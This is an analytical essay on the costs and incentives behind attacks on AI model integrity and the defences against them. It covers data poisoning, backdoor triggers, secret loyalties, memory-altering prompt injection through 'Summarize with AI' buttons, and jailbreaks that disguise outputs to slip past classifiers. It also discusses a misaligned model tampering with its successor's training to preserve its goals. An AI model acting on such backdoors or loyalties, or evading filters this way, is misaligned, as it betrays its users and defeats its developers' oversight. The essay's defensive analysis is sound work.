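In the invented example near the start, corpus poisoning had an expected profit of $185,000 on a backdoor worth $10 million. Suppose the backdoor loses 10 per cent of its remaining value each month during the year before it works, and other people capture half of what is left. It is then worth $1.4 million to the attacker, and the expected profit falls to about $13,000.

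Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack a model's integrity. They think insiders and terrorists are moderately likely to try, though terrorists are less likely than states to succeed. They leave out criminals because theft and ransomware pay better. They give no probabilities or time period for these judgements, so "moderately likely" could mean one attempt a year or one a decade.

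### Criminals

A criminal gang wants money soon. A prompt injection can produce a fraudulent payment the same day, but a backdoor earns nothing until the developer releases the model, and even then the gang has to turn access into cash. It could try to sell the backdoor, but a buyer would want a demonstration, and anyone who sees the trigger can use it without paying.

Banerjee and Aarne describe one way to make money from poisoning. If hedge funds rely on language models for analysis and trading signals, an attacker could make a model too optimistic about certain shares, buy them before the biased advice spreads, and sell after the price rises. They doubt this would be profitable, because it is hard to predict how far a model's opinion will move real trades, regulators look for unusual trading, and the attacker has to time the purchases around the model's release. Simpler financial crimes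 also take much less work.

In the earlier example, corpus poisoning cost $500,000 per success, including the cost of failed attempts. If the bias raised a share price by 1 per cent (an invented figure), the attacker would need a $50 million holding to break even, and a holding that large might attract a regulator's attention. He could get a similar effect sooner by publishing optimistic articles for models to find when they search the web.

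### Companies that want recommendations

A company that wants chatbots to recommend its products can also use planted pages. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web article ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The writer made up everything in it, including the championship behind the ranking, and put their own name first. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the piece's title, the chatbots must have found the article through search rather than training, because no developer collects data, trains a model and releases it in a day.

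The writer had no competition, since nobody else ranks journalists by their hot-dog eating. A company selling running shoes competes with thousands of other pages, many by rivals using the same methods. Suppose a planted page brings in $5,000 of extra profit a month (an invented figure). If four rivals publish similar pages and the five companies split that profit equally, each gets $1,000.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that some companies were using a more direct method. They had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites with hidden instructions telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were ordinary businesses trying to alter an assistant's memory through prompt injection. The count doesn't show whether this increased their sales.

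Poisoning training data is a poor way to advertise by comparison. When Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to favour one brand over another, tuning on clean data removed most of the effect in their largest model. An advertiser would also have to wait for a new model, and the product might be out of date by then.

Poisoning and marketing overlap. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that activists who poison AI do much the same thing as brands that optimise their pages for it (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026). A company that only exaggerates therefore runs little more risk than any other advertiser.

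### The movement to poison AI

The activists who began organising to poison AI in 2026 want to make models less useful for everyone. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes their plan as feeding future systems bad information until they become unreliable. Delay matters little to these activists, and they don't need an effect that only they can exploit. They also gain from publicity, which a spy would avoid.

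Their best-known tool is Poison Fountain, the service that sends crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Participating website owners set up their sites to forward crawlers' requests to it. Its members work for major American AI companies, according to an anonymous source cited by The Register and Futurism. If so, they could do much more damage from inside those companies than through a public website.

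In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues found that the project depends heavily on one developer, who wrote 53.6 per cent of the posts in its Reddit forum and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. About 40 per cent of the forum's threads included a claim that the poison works, while 16 per cent included some scepticism.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Poison Fountain has harmed a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train one on its output. They found 14 of its pages in Common Crawl, all from the developer's own feed, and the one independent copy of the service they checked did not appear there. The poison has no trigger, so a few faulty documents have to compete with a vast amount of correct text and code on the same subjects.

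A separate Reddit group, r/poisonai, started in January and had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews. Its members had a visible success with a false story they posted, which said that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bit him. By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's AI search was presenting the death as fact (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*).

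DuckDuckGo uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Eighteen days is too short for those companies to have trained and released new models containing the story, so the search tool almost certainly retrieved it while answering. Dellinger also puts some of the blame on the AI for wrongly combining several sources. DuckDuckGo's answer appears to have been corrected since. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire, so the activists got international press coverage without any penalty.

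### Terrorists

A terrorist group might want a model to favour its cause or to fail when an enemy uses it. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of backdoored American military drones, but a group with little money is unlikely to reach the data used to train them. It can reach public web text, but testers can easily notice propaganda that changes a model's answers for everyone.

The uncertainty of poisoning is a serious drawback for a group planning an attack on a particular date. With a jailbreak, the group gets an answer at once and can try another model if the first refuses. Unlike a spy, a terrorist group might benefit from claiming responsibility for a failed poisoning attempt, because the claim alone could make people distrust a model. There appears to be no public record of a terrorist group poisoning a model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that better AI hacking tools could let such groups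 attempt attacks that once required a state's resources.

### States and the Pravda network

States have more uses for a compromised model than anyone else. A backdoor could weaken software another government relies on, and a slanted model could influence voters. The potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, so there is more to sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne rank states first among potential attackers because they have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They do not expect states to attack just to make models less capable, because AI is not yet central to weapons development.

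A state can wait a year, but in a crisis it needs to know that a backdoor will work that day. The target may have switched models, and testing the backdoor beforehand risks exposing it. Another intelligence service might also discover the trigger and use it, perhaps against the first state's companies if they rely on the same model.

The best-documented state-linked campaign, Pravda, is much cruder. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* describes it as a network of about 150 pro-Russian news sites. The sites published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, but according to DW, a few of them get only about 1,000 visitors a month. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, argue in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the real audience is chatbots. They quote John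 Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a test with very different results.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
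| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each put 32 times across the four chatbots |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the falsehood | 33.5% | 5% |

The chatbots in NewsGuard's test identified the claim as disinformation in 48.2 per cent of answers, and 18.2 per cent of answers were inconclusive. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

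In their own test, 8 per cent of answers cited a Pravda site, but only 1 per cent used one to support a false claim. All 34 citations came in response to ten narrow prompts about details mainstream outlets had not covered. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable information, not because Russia had manipulated the chatbots.

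Their figure is a better guide than NewsGuard's to what an ordinary user would see, though it rests on only 13 prompts tested on one day. But a data void does not rule out manipulation, because a propagandist who invents a story creates a subject that no reliable outlet has covered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids deliberately. The campaign's value is still limited, because only people who ask about the invented story are likely to see it.

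The articles may still be worth publishing because they cost so little. If copying and translating each one costs a cent (an invented price), 3.6 million would cost $36,000. The people who run such campaigns may also profit even if nobody believes the articles. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the people behind Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Neither test isolated the cause, but the effect probably came from pages the chatbots retrieved while answering. The chatbots in the later test linked to Pravda pages, and Sadeghi and Blachez write about "retrieved data". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looks for an effect through training. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. If these pages survived filtering at Olmo's average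 rate of one in eighty, about 500 would remain.

DFRLab could not test whether those pages had changed a model, because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The lab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model an article's opening sentence to see whether it would complete the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Common Crawl had missed a Chinese campaign's articles because the campaign's sites loaded them with code that the crawler doesn't run.

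DFRLab has good evidence that some propaganda gets into training data, which it concludes is already compromised. But a model can memorize an article without treating its claims as true or repeating them to users. Publicity has also reduced the Pravda network's value, since developers now know which sites to exclude. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the whole network from its training data.

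States can influence training more effectively by controlling their own media. Across six studies, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found state-coordinated material in open training datasets and tested its effects in pretraining experiments. It also found that models are more favourable towards governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, so other differences between the countries may explain part of it.

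The effect may be largest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Governments publish this material anyway, so influencing models costs them almost nothing extra.

These cases support Banerjee and Aarne's view that states have a motive, but all of them involve open bias, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the least worrying kind of tampering. No public case shows a state planting a backdoor. Many of the visible attempts come from advertisers and activists, who are not among their main threat actors. But these groups have little reason to hide, so any list of known cases will overrepresent them.

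### Company executives

Delay and uncertainty reduce the value of a successful attack less for an executive at the AI company than for any outsider. The executive knows when the next model will come out, can find out whether the tampering worked, and can make the model loyal to himself alone. Banerjee and Aarne think a sudden jump in AI capabilities would give executives an unprecedented temptation to do this. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what concentrated power can lead to without accountability.

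Executives already have a lot of legitimate control over what their models do, so a secret loyalty is worth to them only what it adds to that control. It could help an executive get around the board, influence politicians without their knowledge, or keep some control after being dismissed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that if an executive openly wrote the loyalty into the model's published rules, regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny might be able to deal with it.

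### A backdoor needs a trigger

A backdoor does nothing until the model reads its trigger. If the backdoor turns off the model's safeguards, the attacker can type the trigger into his own conversation. If he wants to sabotage somebody else's work, he has to get the trigger into material that person's model will read.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that Chinese intelligence could use the people it already has inside Western companies and government agencies. An insider would add a particular variable name or string to a file, and the company's coding model would write unsafe code when it encountered that text. Someone who can edit those files could also insert a flaw directly, but an odd variable name is much less incriminating than malicious code.

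The cost of delivering the trigger can decide whether a backdoor is worth having. At the invented prices used earlier, which included $100 per target for prompt injection, corpus poisoning became cheaper than prompt injection above 5,000 targets. If the attacker can deliver the trigger by email for 10 cents, that threshold hardly changes. If he has to recruit someone at each target for $50,000 (also an invented price), prompt injection is cheaper however many targets there are.

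An attacker who can send text to an agent can try a prompt injection without first planting a backdoor. A backdoor is therefore worth the extra money only if it works more reliably or attracts less attention. It may do both, since its trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase that would get past filters meant to catch hidden instructions.

With a natural trigger, such as the company name that Hu and colleagues used, the attacker does not have to deliver the trigger but cannot control when the backdoor activates. It may activate during the developer's tests, or so often that customers notice. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers together, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. This makes accidental discovery less likely, but the attack fails if either trigger is missing. For example, if each trigger independently appeared in 80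 per cent of the target's tasks (an invented figure), both would appear together in 64 per cent.

### When a model can pass on its loyalty

A successful attack could become worth much more once AI models do most of the work of building their successors. A model secretly loyal to the attacker could give the next model the same loyalty while writing its training code, generating its data and checking the results. The attacker would then pay for one attack and benefit from every model that followed. This is the main reason Tom Davidson thinks data poisoning could become catastrophic.

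Suppose the first compromised model is worth *v* to the attacker and each new generation is worth *g* times as much as the last. Let *h* be the chance that a loyal model passes on its loyalty without anyone catching it. Over *n* generations, the expected prize is

*V = v × (1 + gh + (gh)² + … + (gh)^(n−1))*

The table assumes that the value doubles with each generation and that there are five generations. All the numbers are invented.

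| Chance of passing on the loyalty (*h*) | Expected prize |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3*v* |
| 50% | 5*v* |
| 90% | 22.4*v* |

Each later generation adds less to the prize than the one before if *gh* is below 1, and more if it is above 1. In the second case, most of the prize comes from models that don't exist yet. Auditing can therefore reduce the prize considerably even if it misses most of the compromised models. If loyalty would otherwise pass to a successor 90 per cent of the time and auditors catch one compromised successor in five, *h* falls to 72 per cent and the prize falls from 22.4*v* to 11.8*v*.

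The argument assumes that a model can recognise an opportunity to influence its successor, act on it competently and hide what it has done. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the intelligence and awareness for this, though they expect that to change. The argument also assumes that the model has enough control over its successor's training. If people or models from other companies check the code and data, the model may have few chances to do this.

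Experiments partly support the idea that traits can pass between models. In both the subliminal learning research and *Phantom Transfer*, a model picked up another model's preferences by training on its outputs. This suggests that a loyalty could spread without any scheming if a developer trains new models on old models' outputs. But a liking for owls or the United Kingdom is far simpler than a plan to serve someone in secret. In both cases, the researchers also told the first model what to like and chose to train the second on its answers.

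A loyalty might also weaken or change as it passes from model to model, or another attacker could replace it with his own. A criminal who wants money quickly has no use for a loyalty that lasts several generations, so this larger prize matters mostly to states and executives. It could also matter to a misaligned model, which might tamper with its successor's training to preserve its own goals, in which case there would be no human attacker to deter.

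An attacker may not need to wait for more capable models before planting the text. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the difference between a simple backdoor and a secret loyalty lies mainly in the model's abilities, so the same poisoning technique could produce a crude bias today and a scheming model later. Developers reuse old crawls, so text planted now could still be in the training data for those later models.

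## What each defence costs and which attacks it stops

Every defence takes money, computing power, useful training data or researchers' time from the developer. Some work against several kinds of attack and others against only one.

| Control | Corpus poisoning | Insiders | Weight theft | Attacks in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Partly: hides the filtering rules | Yes | Yes | Partly: limits what an agent can do |
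| Logging | Helps trace it | Helps trace it | Helps trace it | Helps trace it |
| Signing | Partly: reveals changes made after collection | Yes, against model swaps | Partly: stops a thief swapping in a tampered copy | No |
| Approval by two people | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Insider programme | No | Yes | Yes, if the thief is an employee | No |
| Model audits | Partly | Partly | No | Partly: find weaknesses to fix |
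| Limits on outgoing data | No | No | Yes | Partly, if they also apply to agents |
| Data filtering | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Provenance records | Help trace it | Help trace it | No | No |
| Comment-aware text extraction | Yes, for planted comments | No | No | No |
| Input and output filters | No | No | No | Yes |

Only access control and logging help against all four attack routes. Access control gives each person or program only the permissions their work requires. Logging helps mostly after an attack has happened.

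### Filtering the training data

A data filter scores each document and discards those that look harmful or suspicious. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it processes. A filter with 1 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10^22 operations to process 20.7 trillion tokens, the size of JoyAI-LLM Flash's corpus. At the invented chip speed and price used earlier, that would cost about $58,000. A filter with 100 billion parameters might detect subtler poison but would cost $5.8 million.

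The clean text that a filter discards can be worth more than the computing needed to run it. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean text (an invented rate), it would discard 207 billion clean tokens to catch the 420,000 poisoned ones that Souly and colleagues used, or roughly 500,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one. If a stricter setting caught 99.9 per cent of the poison instead of 99 per cent, an attacker would have to plant ten times as much. But if that setting also raised false alarms to 5 per cent, the developer would lose another 828 billion clean tokens.

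Filters don't make their mistakes at random, as the developer of the Beam model found with text on science, code and mathematics. Those mistakes could therefore matter more than losing a random 1 per cent of a corpus, which would hardly matter. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even fairly good poison filters will make models less capable, but they don't estimate by how much.

Comment-aware text extraction loses much less data, because the developer keeps the rest of each page. The ordinary extractor that Graf and colleagues tested kept 71.9 per cent of planted comments. One that recognised comment sections and let through only 5 per cent (an invented rate) would raise the number of comments an attacker has to post from 6,300 to about 91,000. The developer would lose some useful discussion, and the attacker could still use his own websites or public code.

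Filters need protection too. Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the work between teams, so that one handles spam, for example, and another looks for hidden messages. An insider on one team then can't learn how to get past the whole system. But people who can't see one another's work may build worse filters, and the few who know the whole pipeline become more powerful. Developers can also plant known bad samples, called canaries. If the filter starts letting them through, somebody may have tampered with it.

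### Recording where the data came from

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and how they changed it. If a model generated the data, the record should name that model, because a tampered model could pass on its traits through the data it generates.

A basic record of the addresses and dates of the 3.15 billion web pages in Olmo's final mix would take up only 630 gigabytes, at 200 bytes per page (an invented size). It is harder to keep each page linked to its source while software cleans, merges and rewrites the text. The developer also has to prevent people from editing the record, for instance by using storage that allows each entry to be written only once.

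Once somebody finds a poisoned document, provenance records let the developer look for others from the same website or vendor and keep them out of the next model. If the records also show which data each model used, the developer can work out which models to investigate. Provenance doesn't identify poison, since a planted comment has a genuine web address.

### Signing models and approving changes

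A checksum shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The developer signs a checkpoint with a secret key, and every server checks the signature before running the model. At a hypothetical 1 gigabyte per second, computing the checksum of a hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take 33 minutes, so the computing cost is trivial. Most of the expense is in protecting the key and ensuring that no server runs an unsigned model. The system prompt also needs a signature, or somebody could change the model's behaviour without touching the weights.

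Like a checksum, a signature doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the developer added it.

Signing is much less useful during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Developers could save the model at each step. Using invented figures again, a 2-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps would need 200,000 terabytes of storage, which would cost $2 million a month at $10 per terabyte. Banerjee and Aarne would also like developers to save some of the other numbers used in training, which would multiply the bill, and they expect storage to be a major bottleneck. Saving the model only every thousandth step would cut the $2 million to $2,000, but an intruder could hide a change among the steps in between.

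Requiring two people to approve changes to datasets as well as model releases takes up reviewers' time. To use invented figures, if a company made 200 such changes a week and a reviewer spent half an hour on each at $200 an hour, the reviews would cost about $1 million a year. The control is much less useful if reviewers approve changes without reading them, which becomes more likely as the number of requests grows.

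### Vetting staff and limiting outgoing data

An insider programme combines background checks, monitoring for unusual access and ways for staff to report concerns. It helps against sabotage and theft. The direct cost is mostly salaries, but tighter security also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting research secrets from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare.

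Banerjee and Aarne say that many integrity controls impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this discourages companies from adopting them, but they give no figures for the loss. If a company spends $1 billion a year on research (an invented figure), controls that slow that research by 3 per cent cost $30 million a year, three times as much as the $10 million insider programme in the earlier example.

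Limits on outgoing data slow down a thief trying to copy the weights, but they also slow down the developer. Under the limit in the earlier example, the developer would also need 23 days to send its own model to a new data centre. The developer would probably build a faster channel for its own use, and thieves would then try to get into it.

A customer can apply the same idea to an agent by restricting which addresses it can contact. This could stop a prompt injection from sending files to a stranger. It could also stop the backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, which has to fetch a program from the attacker's address. But an agent that can't reach most of the internet is less useful.

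### Auditing the finished model

Auditors can question a model, examine its internals, or do both. Questioning it, known as black-box testing, is cheaper but often misses backdoors. Examining its internals requires access to the weights, and each auditor given that access is another person who could steal the model or have their account taken over.

Auditors' wages are small next to the price of a frontier model. The first attempt in the blind audit by Taylor and colleagues took 160 person-hours, which would cost $32,000 at $200 an hour. Delay could cost far more. If a new model would earn an extra $10 million a week (an invented figure), holding it back for two weeks of testing would cost $20 million in lost sales. Developers therefore have a reason to test earlier versions while training continues, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend automated tests at every checkpoint. Running these tests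 on a very large model uses a lot of computing power, and developers still need to check the final version.

A developer that still suspects a model after an audit can also monitor it in use and block actions that look harmful.

### Filters on a model in use

Anthropic has published unusually precise costs for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company writes rules about what is allowed, uses them to generate example conversations, and trains the filters on those conversations.

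Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 per cent. Because it checked requests and answers separately, attackers could get past it by having the model disguise its answer. For example, they got the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

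Anthropic then tried a filter that reads each answer together with the request. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks in tests by people, but increased computing by 50 per cent. To reduce that, the company added a small program called a probe, which needs little computing. The probe reads internal numbers that the model already produces as it writes an answer, and that partly reflect whether the request is harmful. It sends only suspicious conversations to the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the combined system needs one-fortieth of the computing that the filter would need alone.

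The new system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs and wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. If a developer spent a hypothetical $1 billion a year running its models, the new system would add about $10 million, compared with the $237 million the first version would add. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break the new system. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

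These are the company's own results, and they cover only a narrow set of dangerous subjects. A filter that also covered hacking, fraud and other harms might cost more or make more mistakes. Prompt injection is also harder for this kind of filter to detect, because an instruction to forward an email is harmful only if the user didn't want it, whereas a request for nerve agent instructions is suspicious whoever makes it.

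### Why companies may spend too little

When a service stops working, customers complain, ask for refunds or switch to a competitor, so the developer has a strong reason to prevent outages. A customer whose coding model occasionally inserts a security flaw may never notice. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will be enough to fund the research and engineering that integrity requires.

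Much of the harm also falls on people outside the company. The $1 million data filter in the earlier example made a $500 million loss one percentage point less likely, which avoided an expected $5 million in losses. Suppose the developer would bear only $50 million of that loss, mostly through customers leaving. The filter then saves the developer $500,000, half of what it costs. If customers would discover the tampering only one time in ten, the saving falls to $50,000 (the new numbers are invented too). The filter is still worth buying for society, but the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

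The counter-argument is that a developer's reputation is worth much more than $50 million. Governments and banks might abandon a company that supplied them with a backdoored model, and Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies have reputational reasons to protect integrity. With the same one-in-ten chance of discovery, the filter pays for itself if exposure would cost the developer more than $1 billion, which is quite plausible for a leading AI company.

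Concern for reputation motivates developers to defend their models most when customers can compare products. Several developers publish their success rates against prompt injection, and the rates have improved quickly. Customers have no similar way to compare how well developers screen their training data. Concern for reputation can even discourage a company from looking for tampering, because it might find some and have to tell people. The prospect of a scandal is therefore a good reason to spend money on prevention, but a less reliable reason to investigate a model already on sale.

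Large customers such as the federal government could provide some of the pressure to improve security that AI companies now lack. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which experts try to compromise AI companies. Participation would be voluntary at first, but by the third year the government could require it of developers with large federal contracts.

### What companies agreed to in late 2026

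On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

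The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met officials on 3 December and agreed to dates.

| By | What each company should have in place |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Its own safety-monitoring team, an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

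Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Anthropic had already gone further. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and on 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

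Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement isn't a real check because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

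OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

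Embedded evaluators cost more than a brief test before release. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, about 3,800 working hours, which would cost about $770,000 at $200 an hour. The argument for paying more is that some problems arise long before a model is finished. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor while its developer is using it internally.

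These commitments do little so far to protect training data from outsiders. The training controls mentioned in Mascellino's summary of the accord concern what models can do and how they behave, not where their data came from. Apollo's four areas of study, listed in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), include whether training encourages models to undermine oversight, but not the source of the data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. The review might reveal the effects of poisoning but wouldn't trace the source.

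Amodei's promise comes closest, because he wants evaluators to help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Evaluators with that access could ask to see data records and filters. The public might learn little about the results, since Anthropic considers that training information can be too commercially sensitive to publish. The six signatories could also include data filtering and provenance in the minimum standards due on 31 January.

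## How to divide a limited defence budget

A developer needs more than a list of controls and their prices to decide how much to spend in total and how to split the money. Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) sets out the standard model for choosing the total. The model covers one firm protecting one asset against one threat, so it suits a developer defending a single attack route better than one defending four.

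### The best spend on one route

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *v* if the developer spends nothing extra, and a success does damage *D*. Spending *z* lowers the chance of success, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The simplest formula Gordon and Loeb use for this is

*chance of success = v / (az + 1)*

where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The developer's total cost is the expected damage plus the spending:

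*total cost = vD / (az + 1) + z*

An extra dollar reduces the expected damage by *avD* / (*az* + 1)². The developer should keep spending until that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when (*az* + 1)² = *avD*. Solving for *z* gives the best spend:

*z = (√(avD) − 1) / a*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a breach would cost $1,000 million, the chance of one is 20 per cent, and *a* is 0.1 per million dollars. Then *avD* is 20, its square root is about 4.47, and the best spend is about $35 million. Spending that much cuts the chance of a breach to 4.5 per cent and the expected damage from $200 million to $45 million.

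The best amount to spend is 17 per cent of the original expected loss. With this formula it can never exceed 25 per cent, which it reaches only when *avD* is 4. Gordon and Loeb also consider formulas that raise (*az* + 1) to a power *b*, so that money reduces the risk faster. The ceiling is then (*b* / (*b* + 1))^(*b* + 1), which approaches 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, as *b* grows. In the example, 37 per cent would be $74 million. They found the same 37 per cent limit for a second family of formulas but left open whether it holds for others.

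The example assumes that somebody is certain to attack. If the chance of an attempt is only 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the best amount to spend falls to about $4 million. At 5 per cent or below, the developer should spend nothing. This makes it hard for a developer worried about backdoors to set a budget, because nobody can estimate the chance of an attempt that precisely. Banerjee and Aarne say only that insiders and terrorists are "moderately likely" to try.

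Gordon and Loeb also show that the most exposed asset isn't always the best one to protect. In their second family of formulas, securing very exposed information costs so much that the money does more good elsewhere. With one set of values, spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach beforehand is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Public training data may be too exposed to be the best use of the money, since a developer can't control who publishes on the web.

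Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets from their analysis. A firm facing ruin would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid it, so their 37 per cent ceiling does not apply to government spending on preventing the theft of a dangerous model.

### Splitting a budget between programmes

A developer that can't afford everything can apply the same reasoning to each programme. It should move money to wherever the next dollar saves most, until the last dollar spent on each programme saves the same amount. The table shows this method applied to a $20 million budget, using the formula above and invented figures.

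| Programme | Expected loss without it | *a*, per $ million | Best share of the budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | $100 million | 0.1 | $12.5 million | $44.5 million |
| Filters and limits on models in use | $40 million | 0.2 | $5.0 million | $19.9 million |
| Screening of training data | $20 million | 0.5 | $2.5 million | $8.9 million |

This split leaves an expected loss of $73 million. Spending the whole $20 million on access controls, which address the largest risk, would leave $93 million.

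Poisoning accounts for only an eighth of the expected loss in this example, but the first dollar spent on screening data saves $10, the same as the first dollar spent on access controls. This follows from the assumption that a few cheap data measures are very effective. The last dollar spent on each programme still saves about $2, so this developer should also ask for a larger budget.

### When the attacker changes route

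These calculations treat an attack like a fire or a flood, which doesn't respond to what the owner does. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they leave out how attackers change strategy after a defender invests.

British banks saw this happen when they introduced chip cards. Fraudsters kept cloning cards, but withdrew money at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Losses on purchases made without the card present also rose much higher than forecast.

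To see how displacement affects a developer's choices, suppose a state can pick one of the four routes. The table gives the state's expected payoff from each, *pV* − *C* − *qL*, in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Chance of success | Prize | Cost | Expected penalty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 20% | 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Weight theft | 10% | 200 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
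| Attack in use | 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Corpus poisoning | 2% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The state recruits an insider because it expects a payoff of $10 million from that route, compared with $8 million from stealing the weights. If the developer halves an insider's chance of success, the expected payoff from recruiting one falls to zero, but the state can steal the weights instead. The control therefore reduces the state's expected payoff by only $2 million.

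| Routes on which the developer halves the chance of success | State's best remaining route | Its payoff | What the state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft only | Insider | 10 | 0 |
| Insider only | Theft | 8 | 2 |
| Insider and theft | Attack in use | 2 | 8 |
| Insider, theft and attack in use | Corpus poisoning | 1.4 | 8.6 |

A control that works against both insiders and thieves reduces the state's gain from attacking by four times as much as one that works only against insiders. This is the best argument for access limits and two-person approval, which the earlier table of controls lists as effective against both routes. Halving only the chance of theft achieves nothing here, because the state wasn't going to steal the weights.

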